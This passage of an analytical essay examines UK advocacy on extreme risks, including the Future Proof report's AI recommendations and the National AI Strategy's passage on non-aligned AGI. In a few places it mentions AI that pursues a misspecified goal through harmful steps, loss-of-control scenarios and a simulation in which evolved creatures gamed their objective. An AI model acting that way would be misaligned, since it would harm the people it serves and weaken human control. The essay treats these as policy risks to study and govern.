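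Ord and colleagues from FHI, CSER and CLTR wrote the joint paper of 7 February 2022, which was shorter and meant for busier readers. They warned that human-level AI could have globally catastrophic consequences if its aims did not match human ones, and that the spread of less advanced systems would probably also contribute to extreme risks. They asked the government to follow AI development more closely and bring more technical experts into the civil service.

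Most of *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy* was about risk management in general. It called for an NSRA that covered risks well beyond the next two years, a Chief Risk Officer and the "three lines of defence" that Ord had already put to the Lords committee. Once these were in place, Britain was to encourage other countries to copy them, arrange yearly meetings of chief risk officers and work towards a treaty. The advocates were asking for the same reforms as in 2020, but could now cite the Lords committee's report in support.

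The government published its strategy, the UK Government Resilience Framework, in December 2022, seventeen months after the call for evidence. Hilton later listed it among small, incremental improvements to resilience, separately from the changes to risk identification, which he valued more.

### The assessment by 2026

AI first appeared in the National Risk Register in August 2023, eight months after the release of ChatGPT. The government classed it as a "chronic" risk, meaning one that erodes the economy, security or way of life over a long period. The Cabinet Office said chronic risks needed a separate process from the register, which dealt with "acute" risks, or distinct events that need an emergency response. James Ginns of CLTR told CSO, in *UK calls artificial intelligence a “chronic risk” to its national security*, that his organisation looked forward to helping the government assess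 chronic risks. Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023) quotes the Labour MP Darren Jones complaining that the register "barely mentioned" AI and that ministers did not know what to do about it.

The separate process produced the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which covers 26 medium- and long-term risks, including AI. This was a gain for critics of the two-year horizon, because the government had now published an assessment of dangers that build up slowly.

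The NSRA's time horizon has also lengthened. According to the Cabinet Office's July 2026 implementation report, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan*, departments now assess the likelihood of each risk over the next two to five years. The advocates and the Lords committee had both wanted this change, but it mostly restores the horizon that officials abandoned in 2019. Five years is still short for a technology whose most serious dangers, in the advocates' view, might be decades away.

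The table compares Hilton and Baylon's main requests with the position described by the Cabinet Office and by Hilton. Hilton reviewed the results in December 2025 in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective*, written under his forum name, weeatquince (2025).

| What Hilton and Baylon asked for | Position by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Include unlikely and emerging risks | A horizon of two to five years, with a separate analysis of chronic risks. In 2025 Hilton still found AI and super-volcanoes missing from the public register |
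| Consider replacing reasonable worst-case scenarios | Every risk in the register and the NSRA still has one |
| Let an independent body review the whole assessment | Expert panels with independent chairs review the risks. In July 2025 ministers promised more outside scrutiny and red-teaming |
| Appoint a Chief Risk Officer who can hold ministers to account | A Head of Resilience, with no statutory powers and no oversight of risk management |

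The two accounts differ somewhat on the second row. Hilton thought the government had reduced its reliance on reasonable worst-case scenarios. In the Cabinet Office's description from seven months later, they are still central to the method, with almost the same definition that he had criticised in 2020. Officials may use them more carefully than before, but they have not adopted the proposed replacement.

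For the longtermists, the register's largest gap is the lack of a scenario in which people lose control of an AI system. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include one. Answering for the Cabinet Office in *Artificial Intelligence*, Dan Jarvis (2026) did not commit to including one. He pointed to the chronic risks analysis and to a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which includes loss-of-control scenarios.

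The new public register followed on 14 July 2026. Jones, by then a minister, presented the update to Parliament and told members that the pace of AI development needed attention. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* reports seven new risks, including cyber-attacks on data centres, water companies and the police, and links the cyber-attacks to the spread of more sophisticated AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the register rates each of these three attacks as 5–25% likely, with up to 200 deaths. Neither account lists loss of control among the additions.

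Ministers can defend this arrangement because fire services, councils and businesses use the public register to prepare for emergencies, and it isn't obvious what a county council should do about a rogue AI system. The scenarios for power cuts and digital outages may cover much of what a council would face. But the label "chronic" fits job losses and misinformation much better than loss of control, which could happen suddenly. By grouping all three together, the government leaves the most sudden AI danger out of the register, the only public document designed for dangers of that kind.

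The risk's absence from the public register is harder to explain now that it has the Prime Minister's attention. In November 2026 Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that the government's AI Security Institute believed, but was not certain, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). The government clearly takes the risk seriously, so the omission is a poor guide to how much officials worry about it in private.

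### How much of this did the APPG cause?

In 2021 Brian and Hilton rated the government's promise to review how it assesses risks as a high-impact success. They claimed credit for 85% of the outside work on it, and a 67% chance that the government would not have made the promise without them.

They justified the first figure with the email, the letter and the attendance at the launch. They knew of one other publication that had called for a review, and saw no sign that officials had taken much interest in it. The figure leaves out the officials' own work, because an attribution share counts only outside organisations. For example, if civil servants had done 90% of the thinking, the APPG could have reported a share of 85% while claiming only 85% of the remaining 10%.

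The counterfactual share does allow for the chance that officials would have acted anyway. Before they began, Brian and Hilton would have put the chance of a review happening without them below 10%. They raised it to about a third because they succeeded so easily that they thought the government might have been planning a review all along.

This reasoning is sensible, but the answer depends heavily on how strongly an easy success suggests that the review was coming anyway. Raising the chance of that from 10% to a third assumes that such an easy success was about four and a half times as likely if the review was already coming than if it wasn't. Someone impressed by the speed of the Cabinet Office's email might think it twenty times as likely, which would reduce the counterfactual share to about 31%. Given how quickly the email came, and how many people were demanding better planning after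 Covid-19, a figure nearer 31% than 67% seems easier to defend.

Four years later Hilton cut the attribution share to 50% and the impact rating from high to medium, putting a question mark beside the new rating. CLTR and others had done much of the work to get the recommendations adopted by the government, so the APPG's share of the total had shrunk. He left the counterfactual share at 67%, which need not change with the attribution share because early advocacy can be essential however much work others do afterwards.

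However, the two sets of scores measure slightly different things. In 2021 the secretariat scored a promise on its own. In 2025 Hilton scored the promise together with the creation of the Lords committee, and his impact rating reflected the reforms that followed. Even if there was a two in three chance that the APPG was needed for the promise, the chance that it was needed for a longer horizon several years later could be different, because the government might have lengthened the horizon after the Covid-19 inquiry anyway. Hilton doesn't explain why the same figure should apply to the longer horizon.

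The revision also weakens the APPG's claim to its funders that it had produced "a major policy success for each £35,000 spent". Brian and Hilton had based that figure on three wins over two years (the Lords committee, the review of risk assessment and the Scottish manifesto promise). By 2025 Hilton rated the first two jointly as medium. He lowered the Scottish promise's rating from medium to low and its attribution share from 95% to 45%, because the Scottish government had still not created a commissioner for future generations and other groups had kept up the pressure.

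Nobody outside the APPG has checked these numbers. The secretariat asked its contacts for feedback, and everyone who answered said the secretariat had helped their work, but the report's percentages are consistent with a survey of about eleven people chosen by the staff. The one independent comparison that Brian and Hilton quote came from a member of the effective altruism community, which was also funding the work. Hilton deserves credit for reviewing his own claims after the funding had been spent and marking most of them down, though an outsider might have marked them down further.

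He is harsher about other organisations. In the retrospective he posted as weeatquince, he writes that impact reporting on policy is generally very poor, even among effective altruists. He says some groups count meetings and newspaper mentions as impact, and others are too vague to check. He also cautions that a government commitment is not itself a policy change. He thinks funders should demand better reporting, and organisations should review their claims after five and ten years.

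Hilton also doubts he chose the right kind of goal. Reforms to how government works in general come slowly, and in hindsight he thinks more work on particular risks might have achieved more.

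## The Future Proof report and its AI recommendations

Hilton and Baylon's proposals for reforming risk assessment did not mention AI. The advocates set out their specific requests on AI in June 2021, when CLTR published *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and colleagues, 2021), a report of about 50 pages. *Future Proof* asked the government to act within a year, above all on AI and on pandemics that people cause by accident or on purpose. It focused on these two dangers because climate change and nuclear weapons already received much more attention from policymakers.

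### Authors, endorsers and timing

Toby Ord of FHI led the work with Angus Mercer of CLTR and his colleague Sophie Dannreuther, a former Cabinet Office strategy consultant. Eight specialists contributed the chapters. Among them, Cassidy Nelson, Gregory Lewis and Piers Millett of FHI covered biosecurity, Sam Hilton covered risk management, and Haydn Belfield covered research funding.

The AI chapter's three contributors were Jess Whittlestone of CSER, Markus Anderljung of GovAI, and Jade Leung, who advised OpenAI on governance and policy and sat on CLTR's board. Leung had inside knowledge of a leading AI developer but also a conflict of interest, which the report disclosed by listing both roles beside her name.

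Seven public figures endorsed the report: the Conservatives Sir Oliver Letwin and Baroness Neville-Jones, the Labour peers Lord Browne and Lord Harris, the Liberal Democrat MP Wera Hobhouse, Martin Rees, and Andrew Weber, a former US Assistant Secretary of Defense. Their support gave ministers political cover from three parties, but not all of the endorsers were outsiders. Rees had co-founded CSER, Browne was a visiting researcher there, and Brian and Hilton list Hobhouse as a vice-chair of the APPG. None of the seven mentioned AI. Weber singled out biosecurity, and the rest wrote about extreme risks or threats in general.

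Future Proof came out on 2 June. A spending review was due that autumn, and ministers had promised an AI strategy, a National Resilience Strategy and a review of biological security. Mercer said in the Future of Humanity Institute's press release that the government must make resilience to extreme risks central to all three. The report costed its proposals where possible, so that officials could copy them into a department's spending review bid.

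### The argument from Covid-19

Ord and colleagues argued that the pandemic had created a temporary opportunity like the one after the Second World War, when Britain founded the National Health Service and helped set up the United Nations. They compared the public's willingness to prepare for disasters to an immune response, which is strong after an infection and then weakens every year.

*Future Proof* then had to connect pandemics to AI. Officials had planned for an influenza pandemic but faced a coronavirus, so preparing only for another coronavirus would repeat the mistake. This is a good argument for preparing for a wider range of disasters, but a weaker one for including AI among them. Officials had expected some kind of pandemic because there had been many before, whereas nobody had ever lost control of a human-level AI system. Covid-19 showed that governments can neglect serious dangers,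 but showing that AI is one requires other evidence.

Future Proof also made a financial argument. It put the cost of Covid-19 at over £300 billion in 2020 alone, based on forecasts of the government's deficit for 2020–21, which rose from £55 billion in March 2020 to £394 billion in November. The priced recommendations add up to £53.4 million a year, plus a single £3 million prize for a technology to identify unknown pathogens. On these figures, they would pay for themselves if they cut the yearly chance of another loss on that scale by about one in 5,600.

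The £300 billion is a rough measure. It leaves out the deaths and includes support payments that moved money from the state to households and firms. A more serious problem is that *Future Proof* never estimates how much any of its recommendations would lower any risk. The one-in-5,600 threshold may have been easy to meet, but a proposal's low cost doesn't show that it would reduce risk at all.

*Future Proof* uses CLTR's usual language of "extreme risks" and insurance. It does not contain the words "longtermism" or "effective altruism", nor does it argue from the number of people who might live in the future. Longtermist ideas are most visible in its definition of existential risk and in Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe within a century. The report omits his estimate for unaligned AI, one in ten, which he had given to the Lords committee.

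One recommendation did depend on a moral claim about future people. When the Treasury compares costs and benefits that fall in different years, it reduces the value of later ones by 3.5% a year. At that rate, preventing £100 of damage 30 years from now is worth about £36 today. Part of the reduction is "pure time preference", which counts a benefit for less just because it comes later. Future Proof recommended setting that part to zero, so that the Treasury would not value people's welfare less because they lived later. It defended this in terms few voters would object to, as fairness to "our children and grandchildren".

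### The account of AI risk

The AI chapter divides the dangers of existing systems into three kinds. Misuse is the use of AI to do harm, for example by faking videos to disrupt an election. Accidents happen when a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car fails to recognise what is in front of it and crashes. Structural risks come from AI changing the incentives and institutions around it. Future Proof says these are likely to take longer to appear, and gives as examples entrenched discrimination, mass unemployment, and power concentrated in a few companies or states.

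This list was sensible for officials in 2021, who already worried about much of what was on it, but it fits less well with the report's own subject. *Future Proof* gives the loss of a tenth of the human population as a rough guide to the scale of a global catastrophe, and a car crash or a fake video would do far less harm than that. It says that the widespread use of existing AI "could lead or contribute to extreme risks", but this part of the chapter never explains how. The clearest route appears later, in a recommendation warning that AI in nuclear weapons control systems could help cause an accidental launch.

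Future Proof discusses human-level AI in a single paragraph. It says that such a system would probably bring great benefits, that progress need not stop at the human level, and that a system whose aims did not match human ones would be an extreme risk. The chapter on research explains this problem more fully under the heading of alignment. A very capable system that pursues a wrongly specified goal may not only fail at its task but also take harmful steps to reach that goal.

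The same paragraph contains the chapter's only forecast. Future Proof says that when researchers surveyed hundreds of scientists about when AI would reach human-level intelligence, "the median response was 2040". It cites no source for this, although it footnotes most of its other claims. Other writers in the same circle gave later dates or wider ranges. In notes from 2019, Hilton estimated a 50% chance by around 2040 to 2050. UnHerd, an online magazine, reported a week after the launch that surveys in 2014 and 2016 had found a median estimate of a 50% chance by 2050 and 90% by 2075.

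If *Future Proof* was drawing on the same surveys, its date was at the early end of the range. Its wording also hid that the typical respondent to such a survey sees an even chance that the technology will come after the year given or never. UnHerd's columnist was sympathetic to the report but doubted the surveys, since only about a third of the people asked had replied and they may not have represented the field. The table at the front of *Future Proof* is more careful and says only that some experts see a significant chance of human-level AI in the coming decades, and that there is widespread debate.

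### What the authors asked for

The AI chapter makes five recommendations, and three more about AI appear in other chapters.

| Recommendation | Chapter | Yearly price |
|---|---|---|
| Track progress in AI and its effects | AI | £600,000 |
| Bring technical experts into government | AI | £1.5 million |
| Keep AI out of nuclear command | AI | None given |
| Stress-test computer and AI systems throughout their lives | AI | £200,000 |
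| Change the definition of lethal autonomous weapons | AI | None given |
| Set up a safety regulator for defence software, including AI | Risk management | £5 million |
| Provide free computing for beneficial uses of AI and for safety research | Research | £35 million |
| Fund more technical research on AI safety | Research | None given |

*Future Proof* warned that Britain risked always reacting to AI after the event. It recommended that a team inside government choose and track measures of AI progress, either as a new body or as an expansion of the monitoring that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, already did. Part of the £600,000 would pay for outside research.

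Two months later, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) gave the full reasoning in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. Jack Clark of Anthropic had also helped with *Future Proof*. The two argued that AI researchers already published plenty of useful data, but governments made no systematic use of it. Officials could count papers to see which fields were growing, follow scores on standard tests, and estimate how much computing power each advance had needed.

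Officials would learn more by combining these measures. For example, researchers test image recognition on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Others have built harder versions from confusing photographs, or from cartoons and sculptures of the same objects. If scores rose quickly on the original and slowly on the harder versions, officials would know that the systems were improving faster than they were becoming dependable. They could then fund research on reliability or look more closely at products already on sale.

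Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to test products that ordinary customers could buy and to read published research, rather than seek privileged access to companies' internal work. This made the proposal easier for companies to accept but less useful against the danger that most worried longtermists. A developer may have its most capable system for months before releasing it, and a government that sees only public products will learn about it late.

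The second proposal was to place AI specialists in Parliament and the civil service through a British version of TechCongress, an American scheme that places technologists in Congress. *Future Proof* also recommended permanent technical posts in departments such as the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence, a fund to help agencies pay specialist salaries, and AI training for existing officials, modelled on the Treasury's scholarships in economics.

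Future Proof did not specify how the £1.5 million would be divided between these. In his evidence to the Lords committee, Ord had estimated that officials would cost about £87,000 each, and at that rate the money would pay for 17. AI specialists could earn much more in industry, so the real number would probably have been lower.

The first two proposals seem to have come from the same evidence. Together they cost £2.1 million, close to the £2.19 million Ord had requested for technical experts and a team to monitor AI. He had included that sum in the £8.26 million total for his three lines of defence. *Future Proof* prices the three lines at £8.3 million and then lists the experts and the monitoring separately, so it may count the same £2 million twice.

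The third recommendation concerned nuclear command, control and communications, the systems a state uses to detect an attack and give orders to its nuclear forces. False alarms have nearly caused a launch before. *Future Proof* argued that AI or other automation would make an accidental launch more likely, without benefits large enough to justify the risk. It asked the Ministry of Defence to work out how Britain could credibly promise to keep AI out of these systems, then to make the promise and press other countries to do the same.

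*Future Proof* compared its proposal on AI and nuclear weapons with a much narrower one from the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The American proposal said that only a human should be able to authorise the use of nuclear weapons, so a military could still use AI to interpret warnings of an attack. *Future Proof* would have ruled this out too, with good reason, because human authorisation offers little protection if the person is acting on a false warning from a machine. But the wider promise is harder to keep and to check, because officials would need to decide which software counts as AI, and a rival could not easily inspect it.

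Future Proof also recommended a second promise, that Britain would not conduct cyber operations, even to gather intelligence, against the nuclear command systems of any country that had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. There was a case for restraint, because an intrusion during a crisis might look like preparation for an attack. But the promise would have applied to Russia and China, and the report did not discuss what Britain would lose by giving up that intelligence.

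The fourth proposal responded to a November 2020 plan for a new defence AI agency. Future Proof recommended that the government stress-test computer and AI systems at every stage from development to retirement. Friendly hackers would attack the software and hardware and try to trick the staff who ran them. Military exercises would include the same kind of attack. According to the report, the testers needed an incentive to find problems because the people responsible for a project have reasons to play them down.

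At Ord's rates, £200,000 would have employed two or three people. They could have written rules for testing the armed forces' systems and checked whether others followed them, but they could not have done the testing themselves. The £5 million regulator in the risk management chapter looks closer to what the job required. It would have been part of the existing Defence Safety Authority, which already had branches for explosives and nuclear safety.

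**Autonomous weapons.** The Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and of choosing its own course of action without depending on human oversight. *Future Proof* objected that this required something close to human-level intelligence. It argued that nobody was developing a weapon that would qualify, so British diplomats at the United Nations were discussing a different subject from everyone else. It recommended a definition similar to those other governments used.

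This change would have cost almost nothing, but a ministry might have had reasons to resist it. Under the old definition, Britain could truthfully say it had no lethal autonomous weapons and no prospect of any. A lower threshold might have covered systems the armed forces wanted to buy.

The most expensive AI recommendation in *Future Proof*, made in its research chapter, was a £35 million yearly fund to give free or subsidised computing to researchers working on AI safety or on uses such as medical diagnosis and clean energy. Many advances in AI needed more computing power than universities could afford, so companies increasingly decided what to study. Congress had already ordered a study of a similar scheme for the United States.

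The fund could have paid for work that companies neglected, but computing power can make AI systems more capable as well as safer. The report also recommended that the fund support open-source alternatives to commercial models. Outsiders can study a freely available model more easily, but its makers can do little to stop criminals from using it, and misuse was the first danger on the report's list. Future Proof did not discuss this conflict. The fund's effects would have depended a good deal on who chose the projects.

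The same chapter asked for more technical research on AI safety, including alignment and ways to inspect how a system reaches its answers. This was the recommendation most directly aimed at AGI, and the report gave no cost for it. *Boosting R&D spending on extreme risks will make Britain safer*, a comment by Belfield and Stokes published on launch day, argued that the research would reduce the risks of unsafe systems and make Britain more competitive. It mentioned Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million a year on reducing existential risk, less than it spent on ice cream.

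### Why the requests were so small

Future Proof devotes £42.3 million of its £53.4 million total, or nearly four fifths, to AI if the computing fund and the defence regulator are included. AI looks like a minor concern partly because the report places these two items outside the AI chapter, where the priced items come to £2.3 million a year.

More importantly, all five of the AI chapter's modest recommendations would change what the government itself did, and none would restrict what a company could build or sell. Future Proof was bolder about biology. It called for companies that make DNA to order to screen each order for dangerous pathogens, and for Britain to push for regulation if voluntary screening left gaps.

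This difference has a simpler explanation than Leung's position at OpenAI, which might make a reader suspicious. Scientists and DNA companies had already written screening guidelines that a government could adopt, but Whittlestone and Clark observed that there was still no accepted method for assessing an AI system's effects or assuring its safety. An AI regulator would therefore have had little to enforce.

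Hilton had been more ambitious in 2019, when he wrote *A policy professional's perspective on preventing TAI risks*, a set of notes he posted unfinished in 2022. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that could bring rapid and radical changes to human welfare or power. He took the methods Britain used to keep nuclear power safe and asked what each would look like for AI.

Hilton's main proposal was an independent regulator of the technology industry, modelled on the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which sets broad safety goals and leaves operators to show how they will meet them. The Office gets 97% of its money from the sites it regulates, and Hilton estimated that its inspectors could solve about 90% of problems with a quick conversation. An AI regulator would inspect samples of companies' work and could require them to ask permission before doing anything especially risky. Hilton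 wanted it to handle everyday safety as well as catastrophic risks, because a company that is careless about small things may also be careless about large ones. It would also have overseen the government's own use of AI, including the military's.

He also suggested an international record of AI systems behaving unexpectedly, similar to the one for nuclear incidents, and security clearances for staff at companies such as DeepMind. Other proposals of his, such as more technical experts in government and public funding for safety research, reappeared in *Future Proof*.

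By 2022 Hilton had doubts about much of the list. He worried that government money for AI research might speed up the development of more capable systems, an objection that applies directly to a loosely run computing fund. But he was still "very very keen" on a regulator that could step in during an emergency and shut a project down.

Nuclear inspectors know how reactors fail and can measure radiation. The obvious weakness of the comparison is that in 2021 nobody could say what a developer would have to show to prove that a very capable AI system was safe. This is the best defence of the smaller requests, since a government needs people who understand AI and some way to measure it before it can regulate it well. Whittlestone and Clark similarly argued that good measures would make it easier to check whether AI systems followed the law. But the European Union had already proposed its own AI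 regulation by then, so rules for companies were not a far-fetched idea.

The requests also followed Brian and Hilton's advice to other advocates, which was to pursue changes the government was likely to accept. Ministers could hire a few machine learning experts without believing in AGI. Hilton had concluded in 2019 that it might not be sensible for a government to formally recognise the risk from transformative AI, because experts disagreed about it so much.

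But an official who read that AI might threaten humanity, and then that £2.3 million would be a good start, could reasonably have concluded that the authors did not fully believe their own warning. Small programmes are easy to cut, even if they are easy to approve. Future Proof also did not say what the government should do if its new monitoring team found that AGI was close. Whittlestone and Clark offered a partial answer for nearer dangers. A surge in research on AI for hacking, for example, might lead ministers to spend more on cyber-defence. The plan for AGI, however, covered only monitoring. That September, CSER raised much the same objection to the government's own plans for monitoring existential risks.

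### Launch and reception

The report seems to have received little press coverage. FHI led its press release with biological weapons and laboratory leaks. It warned about the misuse of AI and about accidents, but did not mention human-level AI. The release's key recommendations included none of the AI chapter's five proposals, and the only recommendation on AI was more money for safety research.

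UnHerd's columnist, who had already written a book partly about existential risk, treated AGI more seriously than the press release did. He explained the danger with an experiment in which researchers bred simulated creatures to travel between two points as fast as possible. The researchers hoped for clever ways of walking or slithering, but the creatures evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over in the right direction. A system in charge of weapons or a power grid might satisfy its instructions in an equally unwelcome way. He called the AI proposals "relatively commonsense" and thought it very wise to keep AI out of nuclear command. His main criticism was that Future Proof could have done more to bring experts like Ord into government.

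The APPG held a launch for parliamentarians. Brian and Hilton do not say how many came, although they break down the attendance at the launch of Hilton's paper four months earlier. The audience was probably small, since the group's events at the time had a median attendance of 13 parliamentarians. Brian and Hilton write that relevant policymakers had widely "picked-up and seen" the report, and that its ideas became the basis of much of CLTR's campaigning on resilience.

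CSER (2022) claimed that the report had been well received "at the highest levels", without saying by whom. It also described a meeting at which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER discussed extreme risks with the minister Penny Mordaunt and the head of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat. The meeting is better evidence of access, though its subject was resilience in general. The government's first real opportunity to adopt the proposals on tracking, expertise and computing was the National AI Strategy of September 2021, and for those on nuclear command, stress-testing and autonomous weapons it was the Defence AI Strategy of June 2022.

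## The passage on long-term AI risk in the National AI Strategy

On 22 September 2021, sixteen weeks after *Future Proof* came out, the UK government published its *National AI Strategy*, a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower". Near the end, the government wrote that it "takes the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. Such a statement was unusual in an economic strategy more than a year before ChatGPT, and some effective altruists credited *Future Proof* for it.

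### What the government promised

The strategy discusses AGI in two places. The first is a short passage near the front on the longer term, which opens with a joke that the great breakthroughs in AI have been "about 20 years away" since the 1950s. The strategy then says that AGI may sound like science fiction, but that concern about AI with aims unlike ours is not confined to the fringes of the field. It puts the effects of existing systems first, and says that AI could disrupt society long before any system "wakes up". It also takes the "firm stance" that the government must watch the technology, take the possibility of AGI seriously and steer development in a peaceful direction that suits human aims.

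The second passage closes the chapter on governing AI and is four paragraphs long, about 300 words. Only the opening sentence is about non-aligned AGI. The second paragraph covers deepfakes, misinformation and attacks on infrastructure, and the third contains the main promises. The Office for AI would coordinate work across departments to assess long-term AI safety and risks accurately, including by "evaluating technical expertise in government and the value of research infrastructure". The government would also monitor progress in AI in a "more precise and timely" way. The last paragraph lists further commitments, including that central government and the security services would consider both narrow and more general AI "as a top-level security issue".

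Together the two passages fill less than two pages of a document of more than 60. A summary table at the front lists 39 actions, two of which concern long-term safety. One was to set up horizon scanning, an organised search for early signs of change, within six months, so that the government would know more about AI safety. The other, with a deadline of a year or more, was to work with defence, national security and leading researchers on catastrophic risks. In the chapter on governance, the aim of this second action is to learn how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". In the summary table, the aim also covers promoting the technology, by finding out what the public sector can do to "safely advance AI and mitigate catastrophic risks".

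Almost everything else in the strategy is about skills, investment, data and regulation that would not hold companies back. The government's launch press release, *New ten-year plan to make the UK a global AI superpower*, led with a future white paper on regulation, a research programme and a review of computing capacity. *Innovation and opportunity*, an academic review by Kazim, Almeida and colleagues (2021), suggested reading the whole strategy primarily as a "signalling" document. That description suits the AGI passage well, since the passage came with no budget or staff and its only near-term deadline was for horizon scanning.

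### How closely the passage matches Future Proof

Ord and colleagues had written *Future Proof* partly for the "upcoming AI strategy", and the two documents overlap on four subjects.

| What *Future Proof* asked for | What the government promised | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| A team inside government to choose and track measures of AI progress | More precise and timely monitoring, and horizon scanning within six months | No team or budget |
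| AI specialists in Parliament and the civil service | To evaluate technical expertise in government | A study of the gap, with no promise to fill it |
| Free computing for safety research and socially useful AI | To evaluate research infrastructure and, separately, to review Britain's computing needs | The purpose of the review was innovation and commercial use |
| More public money for research on AI safety | A general research programme whose "emphasis on AI theory" would support safety | No funding set aside for safety |

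The government had not found the proposals too expensive. It said it had invested more than £2.3 billion in AI since 2014, which is about £330 million a year. The tracking and expertise proposals together would have cost less than 1% of that.

The first three subjects appear within two sentences of the strategy. Technical staff and research computers are not obvious things to examine in an assessment of long-term risk. Knowing how many officials understand machine learning, for example, would not help a minister judge whether AGI would be dangerous. The three subjects make more sense as requests to hire experts, pay for computing and track progress. An official who could not promise money for any of these might well have changed "hire" to "evaluate" and left the rest of the list intact. This is the best evidence in the text that the passage drew on somebody's policy proposals, and *Future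 Proof* contained a list of such requests.

An official could have found much the same ideas in either of two earlier documents, without reading *Future Proof*. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had recommended subsidised computing for researchers in March 2021, and *Future Proof* cites it. Ord's *Written evidence (RSK0033)* had given the Lords committee on risk a set of costed recommendations before the Integrated Review appeared that same month.

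A match in wording is good evidence of borrowing only if the words would be surprising otherwise, as with a coined name, a precise figure or a copied mistake. The strategy's passages on AGI contain no such match. They don't mention TechCongress, the American scheme that *Future Proof* proposed copying, or any of its prices. The closest match is the phrase "the extreme risks that could be made real with AGI". "Extreme risks" was CLTR's preferred term, but it is also ordinary English. The AI chapter of *Future Proof* also uses a different central term, "human-level AI", where the government wrote about AGI.

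Even word-for-word copying would only show where the words came from. An official who had already decided to mention AGI might borrow a phrase from *Future Proof*, in which case *Future Proof* would have changed only the wording. Comparing texts can also miss influence, since a researcher who persuades an official in conversation may have a large effect and leave no trace in the text.

### The claim that Future Proof was behind it

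The strongest version of the claim, made on the effective altruists' discussion forum, was that *Future Proof* had influenced government policy at the highest levels. The strategy's section on AGI was given as the example. Other forum readers were pleased and rather surprised when the strategy came out, and one inferred from its quality that the government had received good advice. None of them cited a named official, a draft or an email. The claim amounts to an inference from the timing and the overlap between the two documents, made by people who had reason to hope it was true.

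No official appears to have said in public who proposed the passage, and the researchers who wrote *Future Proof*'s AI chapter don't seem to have claimed credit for it either. In describing how it gathered evidence, the government gives most of the credit to the AI Council, a committee of outside experts that advised it, and to a survey the council ran with the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for AI research. Judged by acknowledgement alone, the case that advocates influenced the passage is weaker than the case for the APPG's part in the review of risk assessment, where a senior official had at least written a letter of thanks.

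In the online version of the UK government's *National AI Strategy*, the footnotes to the first AGI passage cite three sources. They are *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell; a paper on AI ethics by GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency; and "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence", a 2016 magazine article by Russell and Allan Dafoe. Dafoe went on to lead GovAI, where one of the people who wrote *Future Proof*'s AI chapter worked. The second AGI passage, which contains the promises, has no footnotes.

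The government's cited reasons for taking AGI seriously lead back to the advocates' circle, but through a five-year-old article and a well-known book. Whoever added those footnotes either knew the AI safety literature or had help from someone who did. The footnotes are consistent with a submission from GovAI or CSER, and equally consistent with a young official having read Russell's book or searched for a respectable defence of a claim that colleagues found embarrassing.

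Ord's biography in *Future Proof* says that he had advised the Prime Minister's Office, the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science, so the passage might owe more to that advice than to the report. In February 2022, less than five months after the strategy, *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy* still referred ministers to *Future Proof* for "costed, actionable recommendations" on AI, so Ord and his co-authors evidently didn't think the government had adopted them.

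### Who else could have put it there

The AI Council has the best claim to credit for the strategy as a whole. In January 2021 it published a roadmap of 16 recommendations, chiefly that the government should write a national AI strategy. A slide presentation by the AI Council lists horizon scanning for new AI technologies among the council's aims, so the strategy's promise of "horizon scanning functions" need not have come from anyone worried about AGI. The council's minutes for December 2020 also record a discussion of "the importance of long-term thinking", but it was about how to grow the AI industry.

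The minutes of the AI Council (2021) for 11 March show that work on the strategy was under way nearly three months before *Future Proof*. An official from the Office for AI presented the strategy's "emerging vision and priorities", and members then discussed what they wanted from it. An economist from the same office led a session on metrics for Britain's strength in AI compared with other countries and for whether government policies were working. *Future Proof* recommended that officials measure what AI systems could do. The phrase "monitoring progress on AI" in the September strategy could refer to either kind of measurement, but the surrounding sentences are about safety, which suggests it meant measuring what AI systems could do.

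Long-term safety was not on the agenda that day. But the minutes summarise each discussion in a sentence or two and do not record who argued for what, so a member could easily have raised it without it appearing there.

One member with good reason to do so was Lila Ibrahim of DeepMind, a company whose founders had set out to build AGI. She had joined the council in March and attended its meetings in May and on 9 September, thirteen days before the strategy was published. The government was proud of DeepMind and gave its work on protein folding a separate box in the strategy. If someone from the company had said that AGI was a serious possibility, officials would probably have listened more closely than they would have to a think tank with a handful of staff. Microsoft and Faculty, a British AI company, also had seats on the council.

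Officials could also have written the passage on their own initiative. Logan Graham of 10 Data Science, a team in Downing Street, was at the March meeting. A request from Number 10 would explain why a sentence about AGI stayed in the strategy after every department had commented on drafts. It would also explain why the strategy jokes about AI winters near the start but plainly states concern at the end. This is speculation, however, and Graham's attendance at one meeting is not evidence that he wrote the passage.

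The House of Lords is a less likely source. Its AI committee had reported in 2018 under Lord Clement-Jones, and a follow-up report in late 2020 warned ministers against complacency. *National AI Strategy*, by the law firm CMS, begins its account of the strategy's origins with that second report. In the *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), ministers told Clement-Jones that the AI Council's roadmap had echoed his committee's message. The committee's work helps to explain why Britain had an AI strategy at all, but much less why the strategy mentioned non-aligned AGI. Clement-Jones may have brought the subject into the strategy himself, since he also sat on the Lords committee on extreme risks, which heard from longtermists while officials were drafting.

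These explanations overlap. CSER had already sent evidence to parliamentary committees on AI, and DeepMind's staff and the Oxford and Cambridge researchers had read each other's work for years. The community around *Future Proof* therefore probably contributed to the passage. The case that the report itself contributed is weaker. Without it, the government might well have written a sentence about AGI, but would have been less likely to mention technical expertise, research infrastructure and the monitoring of progress one after another.

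### What happened to the promises in 2022

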